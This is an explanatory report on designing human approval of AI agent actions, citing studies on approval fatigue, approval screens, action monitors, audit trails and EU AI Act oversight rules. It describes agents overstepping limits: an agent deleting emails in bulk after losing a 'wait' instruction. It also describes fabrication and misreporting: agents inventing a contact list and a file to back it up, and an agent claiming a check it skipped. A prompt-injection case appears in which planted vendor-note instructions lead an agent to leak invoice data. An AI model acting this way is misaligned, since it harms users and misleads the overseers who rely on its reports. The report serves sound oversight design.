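In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object to current forms of both step-by-step review and occasional intervention. The first exhausts people, and the second leaves them without the practice and overview they need when something goes wrong. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases it can't handle.

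They add that bad approvals may feed back into the systems. Developers train and evaluate models partly on users' approval, so if tired reviewers accept whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. They do not claim to have observed this feedback loop.

The evidence that supervising agents erodes skill is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The essay findings concern writing rather than supervision, and the developers may have taken that shortcut from their first day. Neither study followed reviewers of agents over months to see whether they got worse. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often, but this measures their behaviour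 rather than their skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong and can increase unjustified trust, and that no screen can fix a working day with too many approvals. A third is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. The second reply seems the strongest because it holds even if the long-term loss of skill turns out to be small.

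Their remedies come mostly from research on automation and on how people use computers, and they did not test them on agents. Some of the other studies bear on them:

| Remedy | What it could mean for the purchasing manager | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view first | She notes what she would need to see before the screen shows the agent's recommendation | Earlier research on AI advice, cited by Mitchell and colleagues |
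| Answer a question about one's reasons | She states which assumption her approval rests on | The same kind of research |
| Review related actions together | She checks a week's orders from new suppliers at once | YoloFS keeps changes reversible until such a review, but its tests do not show how well people review |
| Let software check first | She never sees orders that exceed the budget | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands |
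| Breaks and rotation | A colleague takes over after an hour | Testers refused fewer commands late in a session, but nobody tested a break |
| Regular practice without AI | She assesses one supplier a month herself | Argument from research on loss of skill |
| Separate roles | The person who approves does not need the goods | Argument about incentives |

Writing down one's own view first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In the supplier's case, the manager might write that she needs the review's date, scope and result. When the screen then shows only "supplier approved on security", she can easily see that the date and scope are missing. The question about assumptions comes later, when she has read the request and is about to accept it. She would honestly have to answer that her approval rests on a memory entry, which gives her a reason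 to open that entry.

Both remedies take time. If writing a reason takes two minutes, 100 requests take more than three hours, and people under that pressure will soon paste in the same sentence each time. The remedies are therefore practical only for a small number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so an organisation may have to require these steps against the wishes of the people they are supposed to help.

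### Choosing the decision points

The first step is to count the approval requests a person would receive. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents produce more than people can meaningfully review. It recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and each level of risk. Suppose the company's agents save 300 memory entries and place 40 orders a week, two of them with new suppliers. A person who approved every entry and order would face 340 requests a week, but only two if she decided just on the status of new suppliers.

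Irreversible actions are the clearest case for human approval, because later supervision can't repair them. They may also be rare. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a pipeline that takes 1,000 actions a day would produce eight approval requests a day. However, Claude made these estimates from single actions without seeing the whole task, and nearly half of the actions were software engineering. A purchasing pipeline would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, since every payment commits the company.

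**New premises entering shared memory** need stricter selection. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event together in 2025. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. From then on, every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for the contacts for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

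Someone who saw the file when it was created could have asked where the contacts came from, but nobody can examine every new file, and this one would hardly have stood out. It is more practical to ask for a decision just before an action with outside effects first relies on an unchecked premise, in this case before anyone sent invitations. That would have prevented the outside effects but would not have saved the four days of work. A few kinds of entry, such as a supplier's status or bank details, are worth checking when they are made, despite the extra requests, because many later actions will depend on them. Automatic gates can handle most of the rest.

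Only a person with authority can promote a draft to a decision, but one careful decision can replace dozens of quick ones. For example, the security officer could approve a supplier for orders up to €5,000 until the end of the year. A mistake would then affect dozens of orders, so she should use some of the time saved to read the supplier's actual review.

The support for these three choices differs:

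| Decision point | What tests support | What rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | Agents can undo much of their own damage to files, so people need not approve every reversible step | That people review rare, serious requests more carefully than frequent ones |
| New premises in shared memory | Agents act on unchecked entries, as Hu's and Kwon's experiments showed | That a person at this point would catch the error |
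| Promotion from draft to decision | Software can block actions that lack a recorded confirmation, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues and by Louck | Who should have the authority, and whether that person would examine the evidence |

The most doubtful assumption in Turan's model is that people read serious requests closely when such requests are rare. Someone who sees one a week may instead have stopped expecting anything to be wrong. Anthropic's testers were poor reviewers even early in a session, but they were looking at routine prompts, so their results don't settle the question. An experiment could settle it by showing one group of reviewers a dangerous request among hundreds of routine ones, and a comparable group the same request among a few selected by software.

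Nobody has measured the maximum load either. Reid and colleagues give no number, and the 25 requests in Turan's example are an assumption. A company has to find its own limit, for instance by checking whether reviewers spend less time on each request as the queue grows. When requests exceed the limit, Reid and colleagues advise slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people to make themselves, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

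## What the approver sees and what the record keeps

A manager who decides on only two requests a week can still approve the wrong one if she reads only a summary by the agent that proposed it. Such a summary has the same weaknesses as any other handoff, and it makes the review partly circular because she is judging the agent's work by the agent's own account. Asking the agent for its reasoning doesn't solve this, because the purchasing agent might write that it confirmed the supplier's security approval when it only looked up the memory entry.

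To judge the request for herself, the manager needs to see:

- the exact action, with the amount, account and files taken from the call that the software will execute
- its effects, including any that nobody can undo
- the premises it rests on, and whether anyone has checked or adopted each of them
- the original sources, such as the supplier's letter instead of the memory entry
- what is missing, such as a document nobody obtained or a check nobody made

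Ordinary software can supply most of this from its record of tool calls and the status fields stored with each claim. Omissions are harder because no program can list everything that is missing, but software can compare the case with a checklist. If company rules require a security review report on every new supplier, the screen can include the line "security review report: not on file", which a fluent summary might well leave out.

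### Allowed steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even a complete description of the next action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An attacker has planted instructions in a vendor's note, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep back.

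Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request alone. The supplier's payment fails in a similar way, though no attacker is involved. The payee and amount may both be correct, because the error happened several steps earlier, when "complete" became "approved".

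An agent can also lose a restriction that the user set. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. The software therefore has to store the user's restrictions outside the agent's memory and show them to the reviewer in the user's own words.

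Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top. Below it, the file's history appears next to the exact transfer awaiting approval. Just above the buttons, the reviewer can read that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

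The facts come from a recorder that logs each tool call and its effects and never uses the agent's description of them. To find out where a file came from, the software tracks its ancestry:

*L(z′)* ⊇ *L(z₁)* ∪ *L(z₂)* ∪ … ∪ *L(zₖ)*

*z′* is the new file, *z₁* to *zₖ* are the inputs to the operation that wrote it, and *L* is the set of sources each one traces back to. The new file inherits the sources of every input, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This rule is as cautious as Louck's treatment of tool calls and has a similar drawback, since a harmless file can inherit a sensitive source.

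### How 80 reviewers decided

To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Every participant judged 12 requests by an agent, six legitimate and six malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and some came at the end of 12-step workflows.

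| Display | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The same, plus the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and all recorded events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
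| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger. The first two displays didn't include the user's restriction, so reviewers often couldn't know what the user had forbidden. The log added both the restriction and the history, so the study can't show how much each contributed. A company that added only the restriction to its existing prompt might get much of the benefit or very little.

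Comparing the ledger with the log is the fairest test of the new design because both contain the same facts. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for task type, task length, request order, and differences between people and scenarios, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may help a good deal or not at all. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they did not register it in advance.

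The estimated 5.1-point gain in comprehension is just as uncertain. Only the gain in speed has an interval that excludes zero, and only barely. Reviewers decided 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). The ledger and the log both took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt, and reviewers rated them much more demanding. They therefore suit a few selected requests better than hundreds of routine ones.

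When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests (23%) with each display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed for such cases and propose a diagram of the file's history, but the ledger's rate here was almost the same as its overall rate. The two displays tied because reviewers using the log did better on these cases than on others, which could easily be chance with so few decisions.

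Half the requests in the study were malicious, far more than a company would normally see. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers using the ledger made errors at the same rates, they would approve two or three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. In practice, reviewers who seldom see a violation would probably refuse fewer requests and miss more violations. The study also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. Hossain and colleagues point out that a confident but wrong statement could produce the automation bias the screen is meant to reduce, and they recommend testing whether reviewers notice such errors.

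### Letting software settle the clear cases

The same records can feed an automatic gate. Hossain and colleagues' monitor compares an action's likely effect with the user's restriction and classes it as allowed, a violation, or unknown because part of the history is missing. They tested it without human reviewers on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When the software approved everything, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. Blocking violations and unknowns reduced this to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

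The monitor also depended on the user's restriction. In a separate audit, the full monitor flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without the restriction, it flagged 30, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 cases. Without the links between files and their sources, it flagged 48.

The monitor also needs a complete record. When some events were missing, it flagged 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence. In the supplier's case, a purchase that an employee arranged by phone would leave such a gap, and the manager could ask that employee about it.

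### The approval trail

After the manager decides, the company needs a record that someone else can understand months later. An approval trail records who approved what, on which evidence, within what limits and until when. For the invented supplier payment, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Person and role | Purchasing manager; may release payments up to €10,000; no authority over supplier security | Was she entitled to make this decision? |
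| Exact version approved | Payment request 318, version 2: €4,800 to the supplier's account ending in 2207, with the March invoice attached | Did the company pay what she approved? |
| Evidence displayed | Invoice and order; "supplier approved on security", marked as an unchecked draft based on the supplier's own letter; review report not on file | What could she have known? |
| Scope | This payment only; does not approve the supplier or any later order | Did anyone use the approval for something else? |
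| Conditions | Pay only when the warehouse has confirmed delivery and the security officer has approved the supplier | Were the conditions met before the money left? |
| Expiry | 31 March, or earlier if the request or one of its premises changes | Was the approval still in force? |
| Revocation | None so far; a later entry would give the date, the reason and the person responsible | When did the company withdraw it, and what happened in between? |

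Suppose the payment went out and customer data later leaked through the supplier. A log containing only "approved by purchasing manager, 16 March, 14:02" would point to the manager, whatever she had seen on her screen and whatever conditions she had set. The full record would show that she had made the payment conditional on a security approval that didn't exist, so the fault lay in the software that released the money. If the record contained no such condition, she would have accepted a premise that was plainly marked on her screen as unchecked. If the screen had shown "supplier approved on security" without its status, the company would have to fix the display.

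The evidence field should contain a copy of what was on the approver's screen, because a memory entry may have changed by the time anyone investigates. California's requirement to keep the first draft of a police report serves a similar purpose. The field should also distinguish the documents she opened from those that were only available.

The scope field matters most when other agents read the approval, because they may treat a paid invoice as proof that the supplier is cleared. The memory store should therefore return the approval with its scope.

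### Tying the approval to what happens next

An approval is useless if the software then does something else. Hossain and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which the action carried out could differ from the one the user approved. This can happen when the approval names a file whose contents later change. For example, the manager might approve "the payment in request 318" at noon, and an agent might correct the account number at one o'clock.

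To prevent this, the software can calculate a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. The process has four steps:

1. The software fixes the complete request, including its attachments, and calculates the hash.
2. It builds the manager's screen from that same data, so that no agent can paraphrase it.
3. It stores the hash with her approval.
4. Immediately before paying, it calculates the hash again and stops if the two differ.

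The hash covers only the request, which may stay the same after one of its premises has failed. The record must therefore also list the exact version of each premise, so that the software can check each one's status before it pays. If a premise has changed, the approval lapses and the request goes back to the manager with the change marked.

Under this rule, the manager has to review the payment again even if a delivery charge only changes the total from €4,800 to €4,803, and frequent repeat reviews contribute to approval fatigue. Approving a range from the start, such as any total up to €4,850 to the same account, is better than ignoring small changes. The software should still treat a new payee as a new request, however small the amount.

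### Clicks and judgement

A complete audit trail records who pressed which button and when, but it doesn't prove that anyone thought about the decision. Huang observes that a record might contain 47 "green lights" from a user and still not show where the approved steps were leading. Evidence of judgement has to be something that would probably be different if the reviewer had not examined the case, such as a corrected amount, a question about a missing report, or a refusal of a bad request.

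*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such evidence to decide how much autonomy an agent really has. It is a working draft from a group around MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, and Hsu is a former head of a US banking regulator. A profile is a testable claim that a particular agent stays within stated limits. It specifies the agent's degree of autonomy, its setting, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

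The draft has five tiers of autonomy, from T0, where the agent can only read and suggest, to T4, where it acts without real-time approval. At T2, a person approves every important action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If a bank's logs show that reviewers accept requests by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, even if the software displays an approval button. The bank would then have to assess the risks of an agent that mostly acts alone.

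The draft proposes several measures of whether approval is real, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how often they catch deliberately planted errors. It reports no results and sets no thresholds, and each measure can mislead.

**Time taken** is useful mainly when it is very short. Nobody can check an invoice against an order in one second, though an experienced reviewer may be fast because she knows where to look. A long delay may only mean that the reviewer left the request open during lunch. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with the log took longer than those with the ledger but approved more unsafe requests.

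**Edit rates** include changes that have nothing to do with the facts. A low rate may also mean that the drafts are good. Counting corrections to amounts, dates, sources and claims separately from style changes is more informative.

**Rejection rates** mean little unless you know how many requests should have been rejected. In the study, half the requests were malicious, and reviewers rejected 27% of all requests with the conventional prompt and 45% with the ledger. The ledger's rate was closer to the correct 50%, but reviewers could have produced the same figure by rejecting 45% of requests at random.

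Planted errors come closest to a direct test because the company knows the right answer. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting materially wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect, even if the reviewer approves them. In a pipeline with a shared memory, the software must also keep the planted claims out of that memory, or later agents could treat them as true.

If the company plants 20 errors in a quarter and the manager catches 18, her measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The rate also depends on which errors the company plants. A payment with an extra zero is easy to spot, but a payment that is correct in every field but rests on an unsupported security claim is much harder. Frequent tests may also make reviewers more alert than they would be at the usual error rate. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether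 such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

All these measures become less reliable once reviewers know their employer is watching. A reviewer can look careful by waiting 30 seconds before clicking, changing a comma, or rejecting one harmless request a day. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. A company would learn more by comparing displays or workloads than by ranking its staff, since a low catch rate across a whole team suggests a problem with how the work is set up.

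The results also go out of date. In the draft's worked examples, a profile lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, its tools or its controls. Reviewers who reliably caught an old model's mistakes may miss those of a new model that writes more convincingly, so a company that changes models should repeat the test.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets rules on records and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it operates after it reaches the market.

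Article 12 requires far less than a full approval trail. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specifically require a record of the approver's name, the evidence shown on the screen or the limits of the approval.

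Article 14 deals with oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that, as appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
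- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

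Huang objects that Article 14 doesn't specify whether people must oversee single operations, whole tasks or their outcomes. The wording does leave this open, and a provider could try to comply by asking people to approve each step separately. But a reviewer who sees only "send report.csv" can hardly detect an anomaly in the steps before it, so such prompts would only weakly meet the first requirement in the list. The article also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, although testing them with planted errors would be one way to support a claim that oversight is effective.

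Both articles apply later than lawmakers first planned. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The current dates are:

| System | When Articles 12 and 14 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
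| High-risk systems connected with regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

According to the National Law Review, Annex III covers AI in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers products such as medical devices. A pipeline that screens job applicants is probably high-risk under these rules, while an agent that only pays a company's suppliers probably isn't. An unchecked claim in the screening pipeline's memory could keep someone from getting a job.
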